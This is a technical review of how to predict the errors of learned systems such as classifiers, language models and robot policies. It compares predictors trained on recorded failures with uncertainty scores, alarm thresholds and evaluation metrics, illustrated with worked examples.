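# Predicting the errors of learned systems: training on recorded failures versus estimating uncertainty

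## What is being predicted, and how predictions are scored

Failure prediction in machine learning means judging, case by case, whether a learned system is about to be wrong. This system, called the base system, may be an image classifier, a language model, a robot controller or a driving model. A second component takes in the base system's inputs, outputs or internal activity and returns a number that should be high when an error is likely. Engineers build this component in one of two ways. Some record cases in which the base system failed and train a model to recognise new ones. Others use no recorded failures and rely on signs that the base system is uncertain or that its input is unfamiliar.

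*SAFE* (2025) studies vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In one of its simulated runs, a robot arm begins its task normally and then drops a cooking pot. A timely alert would let the robot stop, backtrack or ask a person for help. *SAFE* reports that VLAs have success rates of up to 80 or 90 percent on familiar tasks and 30 to 60 percent on new ones.

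A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. When it ends, someone labels it 1 if the robot failed and 0 if it succeeded. A failure record is a logged rollout with its label. The term includes successes, because a model needs both outcomes to learn the difference. A failure predictor is a model trained on these records to output the chance of failure. During a new rollout, it outputs a new score every few moments, and an alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold. The labels in *SAFE* cover whole rollouts, so nobody has to mark the second when things went wrong.

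Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, set a classifier's failure label to 1 when the predicted class differs from the true class. The system releases its answer if a confidence score reaches a threshold and withholds it otherwise. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, call the component that raises the alarm a supervisor. The response to an alarm depends on the application, and they suggest that a self-driving car might stop at the side of the street, or a system might send a photograph to a human.

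Predicting individual errors differs from estimating average accuracy. Suppose a tester finds that a language model answers 70 percent of a certain kind of question correctly. That helps in deciding whether to use the model, but it assigns every answer the same 30 percent risk, so the user can't tell which answers to check. Jaeger and colleagues treat making a classifier fail less often and catching its remaining failures as separate tasks. A score may catch failures very well on a poor classifier and badly on a good one.

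### What data a method needs

The least demanding methods of predicting errors need only the base system and, sometimes, its training data. They produce an uncertainty score, which is a number computed without recorded failures and read as a sign of likely error. One such score is the probability that a language model assigns to its own answer, which requires no extra computation. Another is the distance between an input and the training data, but people outside the developer's company may not have that data. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) lists 29 methods for language models, only four of which need training data.

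A second level of methods also uses runs in which the base system succeeded. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a success-only method that fits a score to successful robot trajectories, then uses further successful rollouts to choose a threshold at which only a small, chosen share of successes should trigger the alarm. The third and most demanding level, which includes *SAFE*, adds labelled failures.

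In robotics the first two levels are similar, because the training data usually consist of people demonstrating the task successfully. The second and third are also more similar than they look, because collecting successful rollouts requires running the robot and checking how each attempt ended. This will usually produce some failures as well, which a success-only method discards.

Published comparisons often blur the distinction between methods that learn from failures and methods that do not. The *SAFE* experiments include two rival detectors designed to learn from successes alone. The researchers fitted a second copy of each to failed rollouts and used the difference between the two scores. This is fair because it gives the rivals access to the same records, but the results do not show how the rivals perform without failures. Xu and colleagues made the opposite adjustment. Their setting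 allowed no failure data, so they removed a classifier trained on failures from one rival and kept only its measure of unfamiliarity. Either choice is defensible, but neither comparison measures how much failure records improve prediction.

Some methods combine uncertainty estimates with recorded results. In *See Yourself in Others*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2021) train a network on recorded prediction errors to learn how to weight several uncertainty estimates. Vashurin and colleagues convert raw uncertainty scores into a confidence between 0 and 1 that tracks the expected quality of an answer. This conversion requires a set of graded answers, although the raw scores need no labels.

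Researchers also tend to compare methods only within their own camp, which makes the problem worse. Jaeger and colleagues found four research fields working on failure detection for classifiers, each with its own metrics and baselines. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work on probes for language models. These probes are small models that predict whether an answer is correct from hidden states, the internal vectors a network computes on the way to its output. Of the papers surveyed, 61 percent left out strong baselines trained on labelled answers, and 46 percent left out strong baselines that need no labels.

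### Errors, uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a method and the data it is later applied to. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, which leaves the correct label unchanged (as when photographs are replaced by cartoons), from semantic shift, which introduces classes that the model has never seen and has no label for. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. If it is shown an ape of an unfamiliar breed, "ape" is still the correct label, but if it is shown a meerkat, neither label is correct.

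A failure predictor has its own training data, so it can face a distribution shift that the base system does not. Stacey and colleagues test a probe in five settings, keeping the language model fixed while moving the probe's training data further from the test data. They train the probe on the same dataset they test it on, a mixture that excludes that dataset, one other dataset for the same task, several datasets for a different task, or just one of those.

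Errors, uncertain outputs and unfamiliar inputs do not always occur together in practice. Weiss and Tonella come close to treating them as one thing when they define uncertainty quantification as computing a number that rises with the likelihood or severity of an error. Whether uncertainty rises with error should be tested by experiment rather than settled by definition.

A model can be uncertain without making an error. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of language models, includes the request "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Either faction is a correct answer, so a model that knows both splits its probability between them. With N equally good answers, each gets a probability of 1/N. An uncertainty score based on the negative logarithm of that probability is then log N, instead of the 0 it would be for a single answer, although the model has no gap in its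 knowledge. Similarly, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) points out that a robot's policy may be ready to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Its sampled movements then differ widely even before a successful run.

An input can also be unfamiliar without causing an error. For example, a classifier trained on handwritten digits might read a typed 7 correctly and with high confidence. Real cases can be less clear-cut. Xu and colleagues gave a green towel to a robot that had learned to wipe up spills with white and grey ones. The robot failed most of the time but sometimes succeeded, so the new colour did not guarantee failure.

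The hardest errors for any method without failure records are those accompanied by neither unfamiliarity nor inconsistency. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) combine a measure of unfamiliarity with a check on whether a robot's successive plans agree. They concede that their detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its internal state looks ordinary and its plans are consistent.

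A classifier can also be wrong about an unfamiliar input without being uncertain. Li and colleagues note that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an airplane a dog if the airplane happens to have the features that distinguish dogs from cats. They conclude that a classifier's uncertainty is the wrong tool for finding unfamiliar inputs. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), by contrast, calls model uncertainty the "premier method" for this purpose. But the tutorial describes how uncertainty should behave outside the training data, and the airplane example shows why a trained classifier's uncertainty may not behave that way. The dispute bears only indirectly on failure prediction, since even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise a false alarm on the typed 7 and miss the robot that ignores its instruction.

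### Scoring the warnings

Suppose a language model answers ten questions and gets three wrong, and a warning component assigns these risk scores:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Answer | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right |

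The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Three failures and seven successes make 21 pairs. Among the failures, question 1 has a higher risk score than all seven successes, question 3 has a higher score than six, and question 6 has a higher score than four. That makes 17 correctly ranked pairs out of 21, an AUROC of 0.81.

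A user may care more about accuracy on the answers that remain after the riskiest are rejected. The model answers 7 of the 10 questions correctly before any rejection. Rejecting questions 1 and 2 removes one wrong answer and one right one, which leaves 6 right out of 8, or 75 percent. Rejecting two at random would leave 70 percent on average, and rejecting two wrong answers would leave 87.5 percent. So although this component has a respectable AUROC, it achieves less than a third of the possible gain when two answers are rejected.

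The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) makes the same comparison over a whole range of rejection rates. Plot the average quality of the remaining answers against the share rejected, and take the area A under the curve:

PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

A PRR of 1 matches perfect rejection, 0 matches random rejection, and a negative value is worse than random. For the ten questions, averaging over zero to nine rejections gives areas of 0.872 for the score, 0.700 for random rejection and 0.935 for perfect rejection, so the PRR is 0.73. The PRR also depends on the range of rejections averaged over. *Why Don't You Know?* caps rejection at 75 percent, because a system that declines to answer everything is not useful. Under that cap, at most seven of the ten questions can be rejected, and the PRR of the same scores falls to 0.64.

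One clear advantage of PRR for text is that it can work with quality grades directly. A summary or translation is seldom simply right or wrong, so an evaluator using AUROC must choose a quality level below which an output counts as a failure. Vashurin and colleagues complain that researchers have chosen this level rather arbitrarily, which makes results from different papers incomparable.

AUROC can also mislead when a warning method alters the base system, for example by changing how it trains. Jaeger and colleagues point out that such a method changes which cases are failures, and therefore what it is tested on. Suppose a modified model also gets question 10 wrong, and the risk score for that question rises to 0.99. The AUROC rises to 0.83 even though the model's accuracy drops to 60 percent. Jaeger and colleagues prefer the error rate among the retained answers, averaged over all thresholds,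 which correctly worsens from 0.13 to 0.19. Pooling easy and hard tasks can also inflate AUROC. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a score based on task difficulty alone reached an AUROC of 0.945 overall but 0.500, which is chance level, within a task.

AUROC and PRR measure the quality of a ranking, but a deployed alarm needs a fixed threshold. Balanced accuracy measures performance at that threshold by averaging the share of failures that set off the alarm and the share of successes that do not. With a threshold of 0.75, the alarm goes off for two of the three wrong answers and stays silent for six of the seven right ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.76. An alarm that never goes off would be correct in 70 percent of these cases, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

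For robots, the timing of the alarm also matters, since a warning is worth little after the failure has happened. *SAFE* defines detection time as the fraction of the rollout that has passed when the alarm first sounds, counts a missed failure as 1, and averages over failed rollouts. Xu and colleagues average over test rollouts in general, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. Both measures can be gamed, because an alarm that sounds at the first instant of every rollout has a perfect detection time of 0, as Seligmann and colleagues observe. They instead plot detection time against precision, the share of alarms that belong to real failures, across all thresholds and report the area under that curve. A lower area is better, and an alarm that always sounds no longer scores well.

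### The price of failure records

Robot failures are hard to collect and can be dangerous. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier project that needed about 2,000 robot trajectories, roughly two hours of running, to train a failure classifier. That is manageable for one task, but the time adds up if every new task needs its own collection, and Römer and colleagues doubt that any collection could cover the range of failures in a real environment. The *SAFE* researchers nevertheless gathered 30 failed and 30 successful rollouts for each of 13 real-robot tasks, hoping that what they learned from some tasks would carry over to others. Collection can be much easier for a language model, because a set of questions with known answers yields records as fast as the model can respond. The benefit of having failure records may also vary. When do they give better warnings than the base system's own uncertainty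 or a handful of its successes?

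## Uncertainty scores that need no recorded failures

A classifier's ordinary output already contains a simple uncertainty score. The network's last step, the softmax, produces one number for each class. These numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people usually read them as probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. It answers "cat", and subtracting the maximum class probability from 1 gives an uncertainty of 0.3:

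u(x) = 1 − max_c p(c | x)

This score would be the same if dog had the whole remaining 0.3. Entropy also depends on how the other classes share the rest:

H(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x)

The entropy for the photograph is 0.80, using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if one class had all the probability, and 1.10 (the logarithm of 3) if all three had equal shares. Both scores take almost no extra computation, because the classifier already computes the probabilities.

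The main fault of softmax scores is overconfidence. The softmax always divides all the probability among the network's classes, even when the input belongs to none of them, so a classifier of cats and dogs can confidently call an airplane a dog. Weiss and Tonella add that these scores don't apply directly to a network that outputs a quantity, such as a steering angle, because it has no class probabilities.

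A language model makes a similar choice many times over. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability given the question x and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer y with T tokens is the product:

p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

The uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of this product. Computing it requires no extra text generation, but it does require the token probabilities, so it can't be computed for a service that returns only text.

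Length distorts the score. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a fifty-token answer 0.005. Dividing the negative logarithm by the number of tokens, T, removes this effect, but then one doubtful token, such as the year in a long sentence, may barely change the average. The score also depends on wording. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". Splitting probability between the two raises the uncertainty score, even if the model gives almost no probability to any other answer.

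### Disagreement among models

A deep ensemble is several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. They tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and engineers normally disable it afterwards. If they leave it on and run the same input many times, the outputs vary.

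Averaging the M sets of class probabilities gives a combined prediction p̄, whose entropy has two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + D

The sum is the average uncertainty of the individual members, and D, the mutual information, measures their disagreement. Suppose two networks each assign probabilities to two classes. If both give 50/50, the entropy of the combined prediction is 0.693 and D is 0, because their predictions are identical. If one gives 90/10 and the other 10/90, the combined prediction is still 50/50, with an entropy of 0.693, but each network's own entropy is only 0.325, so D is 0.368.

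Researchers call the average term aleatoric uncertainty (noise or ambiguity in the data) and D epistemic uncertainty (a lack of knowledge that more data could fix). Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that this division is a modelling convention. The same variability can count as either, depending on the type of model and the features it receives.

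Simpler measures of disagreement include the variation ratio, which is the share of members whose preferred class differs from the overall choice, and, for a predicted quantity, the variance across members. In Weiss and Tonella's experiments on image classifiers, the simpler measures often did better than entropy and mutual information. Ensembles ranked best overall, and ordinary softmax scores beat dropout despite their weaker theoretical basis.

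An ensemble of M networks takes M times the training, storage and computation of one. Dropout avoids the extra training but still needs many runs per input. About 20 members or runs were enough for most measures in Weiss and Tonella's tests. The variation ratio was an exception because, with 20 members, it changes only in steps of 5 percentage points, which makes it hard to set a threshold precisely.

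### Agreement among repeated answers

Chen, Da and colleagues note in *Position* (2026) that few developers can afford to train and run several copies of a large language model. A cheaper approach is to ask one model the same question K times, choosing tokens with some randomness. For multiple-choice questions, the score can be the share of samples that give the most common answer.

Free text needs a way to recognise the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy uses a second model to judge whether one answer implies another. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, estimates the probability of each group by counting and then takes the entropy:

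p_k = (answers in group k) / K

H_sem = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

If seven of ten answers mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Marseille, the semantic entropy is 0.80, as it was for the photograph. If all ten mean Paris, it is 0. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing every pair in both directions takes up to 90 judgements by the second model.

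The result also depends on settings unrelated to the question. Chen and colleagues point out that as the sampling randomness approaches zero, the answers become identical and the score stops being useful. Making the test for equivalent meaning stricter or looser also changes how the answers are grouped. An alternative that takes less computation, P(true), is to ask the model whether its own answer is true and use the probability it assigns to the word "True".

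### Distance from the training data

An uncertainty score can also measure how far an input lies from the training data, using the network's hidden state h(x) as its position. Engineers run the training data through the network once and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the hidden states. The Mahalanobis distance of a new input is then

d(x) = √[(h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)]

The inverse covariance matrix rescales each direction by how much the training data vary along it. If the hidden state has two independent features with standard deviations of 1 and 10, an input 5 units from the mean along the first has a distance of 5, which is very unusual, while the same offset along the second gives a distance of only 0.5. The Euclidean distance would be 5 in both cases.

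Measuring an input's distance from the mean of the training data takes one run of the network and a small calculation. Gillis and Trappenberg rate some distance-based methods among the best for detecting unfamiliar inputs, with a fraction of the computation an ensemble needs. But if the training data form two separate clusters, an input halfway between them is close to the overall mean while resembling neither cluster, so some methods measure the distance to the mean of each class instead.

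### Setting the alarm from successes alone

Each of these scores needs a threshold before it can serve as an alarm. Weiss and Tonella argue for choosing the threshold by the false alarms it causes, because known failures may not resemble future ones. Conformal prediction turns this idea into a rule with a guarantee.

Take a robot with 99 successful runs that played no part in fitting the score. An alarm goes off if the score exceeds the threshold at any moment, so only the peak score of each run matters. The operator sorts the 99 peaks from smallest to largest. To allow false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs, the threshold is the peak at position

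(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95

which is the 95th smallest. Now imagine one more successful run under the same conditions. Its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five, and the chance of that is 5 in 100. Ties can only lower the chance. The argument works for any score and any distribution of scores. Xu and colleagues and Römer and colleagues set the thresholds of their robot detectors on successful runs with versions of this rule.

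The 5 percent is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the operator might have collected. The true rate varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. A 5 percent allowance also requires at least 19 successes, because with fewer, the position given by the rule is beyond the largest peak.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. Even a random number generator would satisfy it, because with the threshold set as above, it would raise an alarm in 5 percent of successful runs, but also in only 5 percent of failed ones. Real scores do better, but by very different amounts. Weiss and Tonella set thresholds for a 10 percent false-alarm rate, and maximum class probability came close to that rate on both traffic signs and the ImageNet photograph collection. The same results imply that the alarm missed about 12 percent of the errors on traffic signs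 and nearly half of those on ImageNet.

The false-alarm limit fails when conditions change. In the same experiments, a classifier of handwritten digits got 74 percent of deliberately corrupted images right. The alarm let through 48 percent of the images, and the classifier was right on 96 percent of those. The alarm therefore rejected about 38 percent of the correct answers, although its threshold was meant to reject 10 percent.

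### Errors that repeat

If a language model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if the model had given the right answer ten times. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often a model's repeated answers agree but are wrong. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, for a total of 265,000 answers. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

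Agreement among samples predicted correctness weakly. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1, the largest model, was the most consistent on GPQA. At least 80 percent of its samples agreed in 77 percent of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. Its overall accuracy was 48 percent, so a filter that accepts answers with at least 80 percent agreement would have let through about 71 percent of its errors.

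The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate but less consistent on the same questions, and only about 46 percent of its errors would have passed. So a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, which makes the score less useful as a warning. Ding saw the same pattern in an exploratory check on three Claude models. The GPT-4.1 models date from 2025 and are far behind current ones, so the error rates themselves are a poor guide to newer systems.

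These scores work especially poorly on questions that invite popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of such questions, with five samples per question. The mean entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. Probes trained on labelled answers reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92. TruthfulQA's questions were chosen to elicit confident errors, so the gap between semantic entropy and the probes is probably smaller on typical questions.

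Chen and colleagues build a general argument on this weakness. They regard the following methods as unsupervised clustering, which means sorting items into groups without labels. Semantic entropy groups answers and measures how concentrated they are. Other methods graph the similarities between answers and estimate the number of groups from the graph's structure. P(true), they argue, tests whether an answer falls in a region of the model's internal space associated with high belief. The groups can be tight and stable even when the answer is false, because the calculation uses no information about whether answers are true.

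They also show that the methods differ in which answers they rate as uncertain. They compared the 10 percent of cases that each method rated most uncertain on a set of science questions. Semantic entropy and P(true) had only about 15 percent of these cases in common, while two unrelated scores would share 10 percent by chance. The graph method and P(true) shared about 37 percent. When two rankings differ this much, at most one can be close to the true ranking of errors.

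None of these uncertainty scores uses a record of which answers were right, which is why Chen and colleagues favour methods trained on correctness labels. Describing the other scores as clustering adds little to the argument, because sequence probability, which Chen and colleagues exempt from that description, can also be high for a false answer.

One objection is that an uncertainty score should measure the model's confidence, so if a model is confident in a false answer, low uncertainty is the correct reading and the fault is the model's. The reply is that users need to tell right answers from wrong ones, and researchers already judge the scores by how well they separate the two. This seems right for failure prediction, where the model's confidence matters only because it helps predict errors.

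A more serious objection is that consistency follows correctness closely enough in practice. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this claim into statistical tests. One checks whether correct answers are, on average, more similar to the model's other answers to the same question than incorrect answers are. Across eight datasets for question answering, summarisation and writing database queries, they found widespread support for the claim. In their examples, correct answers cluster together while incorrect ones tend to scatter. Confidence scores built on this tendency, without any labels, could beat the closest existing methods.

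Chen and colleagues reply that such averages are dominated by easy cases, in which the model is uncertain when it makes a mistake. Consistent errors still go undetected, and they may be the most dangerous. Chen and colleagues propose allowing false alarms on fewer than 0.1 percent of correct answers and counting the errors caught. But this test could also miss errors with moderate uncertainty, so it doesn't isolate the confident ones. Ding reports a more direct measure, the error rate among the most consistent answers.

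Ding's results fit both positions. All twelve correlations were positive, as Xiao and colleagues would expect, but most of GPT-4.1's errors on GPQA were highly consistent. How useful agreement is as a warning therefore depends on what share of a model's errors repeat, and measuring that share requires labelled answers.

Some repeated errors may still be detectable from the model's hidden states. Liang and colleagues note that a language model can lose information when it computes token probabilities from its hidden states, and again when those probabilities determine the meanings of its answers. In their example, a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, although its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

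### Ambiguous questions

Ambiguity causes the opposite problem, a false alarm, as with the two factions in the English Civil War. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" Both 256 and 21 are acceptable answers, because the game has 256 levels but stops getting harder after level 21. An error predictor using semantic entropy estimated a 73.8 percent chance of a wrong answer, but almost zero once it also accounted for ambiguity.

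Their method has two stages. A classifier first estimates the probability â that a question is ambiguous. Two small networks then predict errors from the uncertainty scores, E_a for ambiguous questions and E_u for unambiguous ones, and the method blends their outputs:

predicted error = (1 − â) × E_u + â × E_a

This gives the uncertainty score more weight where it is informative. The error rate rose steeply with semantic entropy on unambiguous questions but hardly changed on ambiguous ones. A second version uses a single error predictor and adjusts its output in proportion to â.

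Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested six uncertainty scores on five language models. Their baseline is a small network trained on correctness labels, so the experiment measures what ambiguity adds to a trained predictor rather than to a raw score. The table gives PRR for the blended version with the language model Qwen3-14B. The AmbigQA dataset has many ambiguous questions, and TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, has fewer. "Predicted" means the method used the classifier's estimate of ambiguity, and "given" means it used the dataset's own ambiguity labels.

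| Score | AmbigQA: baseline | Predicted | Given | TriviaQA: baseline | Predicted | Given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.483 | 0.512 | 0.504 | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.738 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| All six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

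Semantic entropy improved by about 0.09 on AmbigQA and 0.12 on TriviaQA. The gains were much smaller when the predictor started with all six scores. Maximum sequence probability beat semantic entropy in both baselines, even though it doesn't require grouping answers by meaning.

It is less clear that ambiguity explains the gains. The classifier detects ambiguity with an AUROC of only about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA, yet its estimates often helped more than the datasets' labels. The clearest case is iterative prompting, a score designed to isolate the model's lack of knowledge by repeating the question and showing the model earlier answers. On TriviaQA, the dataset's labels did not improve this score's PRR, while the classifier's estimates raised it from 0.204 to 0.568. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label.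 But the classifier may also be detecting difficulty, since the language models did worse on the ambiguous questions. The TriviaQA labels came from another language model, so errors in them could also explain part of the difference.

The reported gains may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose their settings for AmbigQA and TriviaQA on the same questions they used for the final results. A third dataset, of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, had 234 training examples and gave erratic results. On that dataset, semantic entropy's PRR rose from 0.086 to 0.533 with the blended version but fell to −0.545 with the other version.

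### Choosing a score for a running system

Speed and access to the model can matter as much as the quality of the warnings. *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, 2026) adds uncertainty scores to three learned systems that manage computers. When the score exceeds a threshold, the system discards the learned prediction and uses a safer fallback. A fallback that needs a lot of computation runs only after the threshold is exceeded. If decisions are urgent and the fallback needs little computation, it runs alongside the learned model so that its answer is ready at once.

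In the first case, Google engineers wanted to predict how much memory bandwidth a new server design would need. They had 1.2 million measurements from four types of server. Six ordinary models had average errors of 6.6 to 8.5 percent on those types but 56 to 94 percent on a new type, Amber. They then trained a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution for each weight. Running it repeatedly with different sampled weights gives a spread of predictions, much like an ensemble.

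Trained on two server types, the Bayesian network had these results on the other three:

| Unseen server | Average error | Uncertainty (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Jade | 12.8% | 1.9 |
| Opal | 11.8% | 3.4 |
| Amber | 56.0% | 15.0 |

The uncertainty score separated the new server on which the model failed from the two on which it still worked fairly well. When the model is uncertain about a design, the engineer can run a detailed simulation or drop the design. Simulations take hours, so a Bayesian network that needs less than a minute is fast enough. However, three servers are a small sample, and of the two on which the model worked fairly well, Jade had the larger error but the smaller uncertainty.

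In the second case, Sinan allocated processors to a social-network application. It worked well with up to 150 users, the maximum in its training data, but its rate of missed response-time targets rose from 5 percent at 200 users to over 22 percent at 450. The fallback was a simple rule that adds or removes processors according to how busy they are. The researchers treated Sinan's model as fixed, so replacing it with a Bayesian network was not an option, but they tested one for comparison.

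Conformal prediction was used differently here than in the alarm rule for robots. The researchers stored 3,850 past cases with the size of Sinan's error in each, and gave more weight to cases resembling the current one. They used the 90th percentile of the weighted errors to set the width of an interval around the new prediction, and the system rejected predictions whose interval was too wide. Because this score relies on recorded errors, it has features of both families of methods. The researchers reported 2 to 11 percent fewer missed targets with conformal prediction and 4 to 16 percent fewer with the Bayesian network. The Bayesian network also made the predictions themselves, so better warnings may not explain all of its advantage.

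The third case allowed only a few microseconds per decision. A small network called Heimdall predicted whether a request to a storage drive would be slow, and if so, the system sent the request to another drive. A Bayesian network took 238 microseconds per prediction. Conformal prediction took about 500 microseconds with 1,000 stored cases, and with 100 it flagged 99.84 percent of requests as uncertain. Computing an input's distance from the average training input took about 7 microseconds. When this distance was large, the system sent the request to both drives and used whichever answer came first.

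Gohil and colleagues compared two distance measures in this case. Mahalanobis distance reduced the average delay by 18 percent and the delay at the 99.9th percentile by 57 percent, and it flagged 17.25 percent of requests. Euclidean distance reduced these delays by 12 and 56 percent and flagged only 5.22 percent of requests. They preferred Euclidean distance because it duplicated far fewer requests.

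They conclude that no estimator is best everywhere. They recommend distance scores for decisions within microseconds, conformal prediction when the model can't be changed, and Bayesian networks when time and design allow. The experiments support this as engineering advice, but they measure how well each system ran rather than how many errors its score caught. For example, sending a request to two drives can shorten the wait even if Heimdall's prediction was right. Duplicating the same share of requests at random would have shown how much of the improvement came from the uncertainty score.

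## Collecting failure records and training a predictor on them

A failure predictor is an ordinary classifier with two classes, failure and success. Fitting one is usually easier than collecting the records, which takes most of the work and is where most mistakes are made.

### From log to alarm

Suppose a company's language model answers customers' questions, and the company wants an employee to check the risky answers before they go out. The company logs each question and answer, the model version, and any signals that a predictor might use. It then labels each answer y = 1 if wrong and y = 0 if right. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) built similar records for *Generalized Correctness Models* from ten language models' answers to test questions. A judge model labelled each answer after being given the reference answer.

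The company must also choose the predictor's features. They can come from the input, the output, the hidden states or uncertainty scores such as semantic entropy, so a trained predictor can use everything that uncertainty estimation uses. Xiao, Patil and colleagues compared a predictor that received only the question with others that also received the chosen answer or the full response. Each addition improved the predictions, and the wording of the response mattered a good deal.

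A feature has to be available at the time of the decision. Robots that fail by running out of time have the longest runs, so the total length of a run would predict these failures almost perfectly in the records, but that length is unknown during a live run.

Logistic regression is the simplest common predictor. It adds up the features x with weights w and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

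p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w_1 x_1 + … + w_k x_k))

Suppose the only feature is the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers, and fitting gives b = −5 and w = 3. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0 and the predicted risk is 0.7 percent. If eight agree and the other two share a different answer, the entropy is 0.50 and the predicted risk is 2.9 percent.

Fitting means finding the b and w with the lowest cross-entropy loss on the n records:

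L = −(1/n) Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)]

The loss for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the actual outcome. A predicted risk of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer was wrong and 2.30 if it was right. If 2 percent of a large group of cases with the same inputs to the predictor fail, the loss for that group is lowest when the predicted risk is 0.02. The output of a well-fitted predictor can therefore be used as a probability, unlike a raw entropy.

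A small neural network can replace the weighted sum. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) attached five layers to the hidden state just before an image classifier's output. They left the classifier's predictions unchanged, so its failures stayed the same.

They also replaced the yes-or-no label with the probability that the classifier had given to the true class. The true class is known for the recorded examples but not when the classifier is in use, so the network learns to estimate this probability. If the probability is above 1/2, the classifier's answer must be right, because no other class can have a higher one. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the answer must be wrong, because some other class has a probability above 1/K. The graded target distinguishes a near miss from a bad error, which helps when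 errors are scarce. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the area under the precision-recall curve for errors was 49.9 percent with this target and 48.0 percent with yes-or-no labels.

The company needs some records for fitting, some for adjusting probabilities or thresholds, and some for a final test. Xiao, Patil and colleagues split theirs 70, 5 and 25 percent. They also tested on the same questions for every model. Otherwise a predictor might do well by matching a test question to a training record of another model getting it wrong.

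### The cost of an alarm

If a wrong answer that reaches a customer costs 50 and a check costs 1, the threshold follows from the costs. Sending the answer unchecked has an expected cost of 50p. Checking it costs 1, assuming that the employee always catches the error. The alarm should therefore go off when 50p is greater than 1, which means a risk above 2 percent:

alarm if p > cost of a check / cost of a failure

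This applies the rule that *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives for choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. If the employee caught only 80 percent of errors, a check would save 40p on average and the threshold would rise to 2.5 percent. In the entropy example, one dissenting answer in ten gives a risk of 1.8 percent and no alarm, while two dissenting answers that match each other give a risk of 2.9 percent and an alarm.

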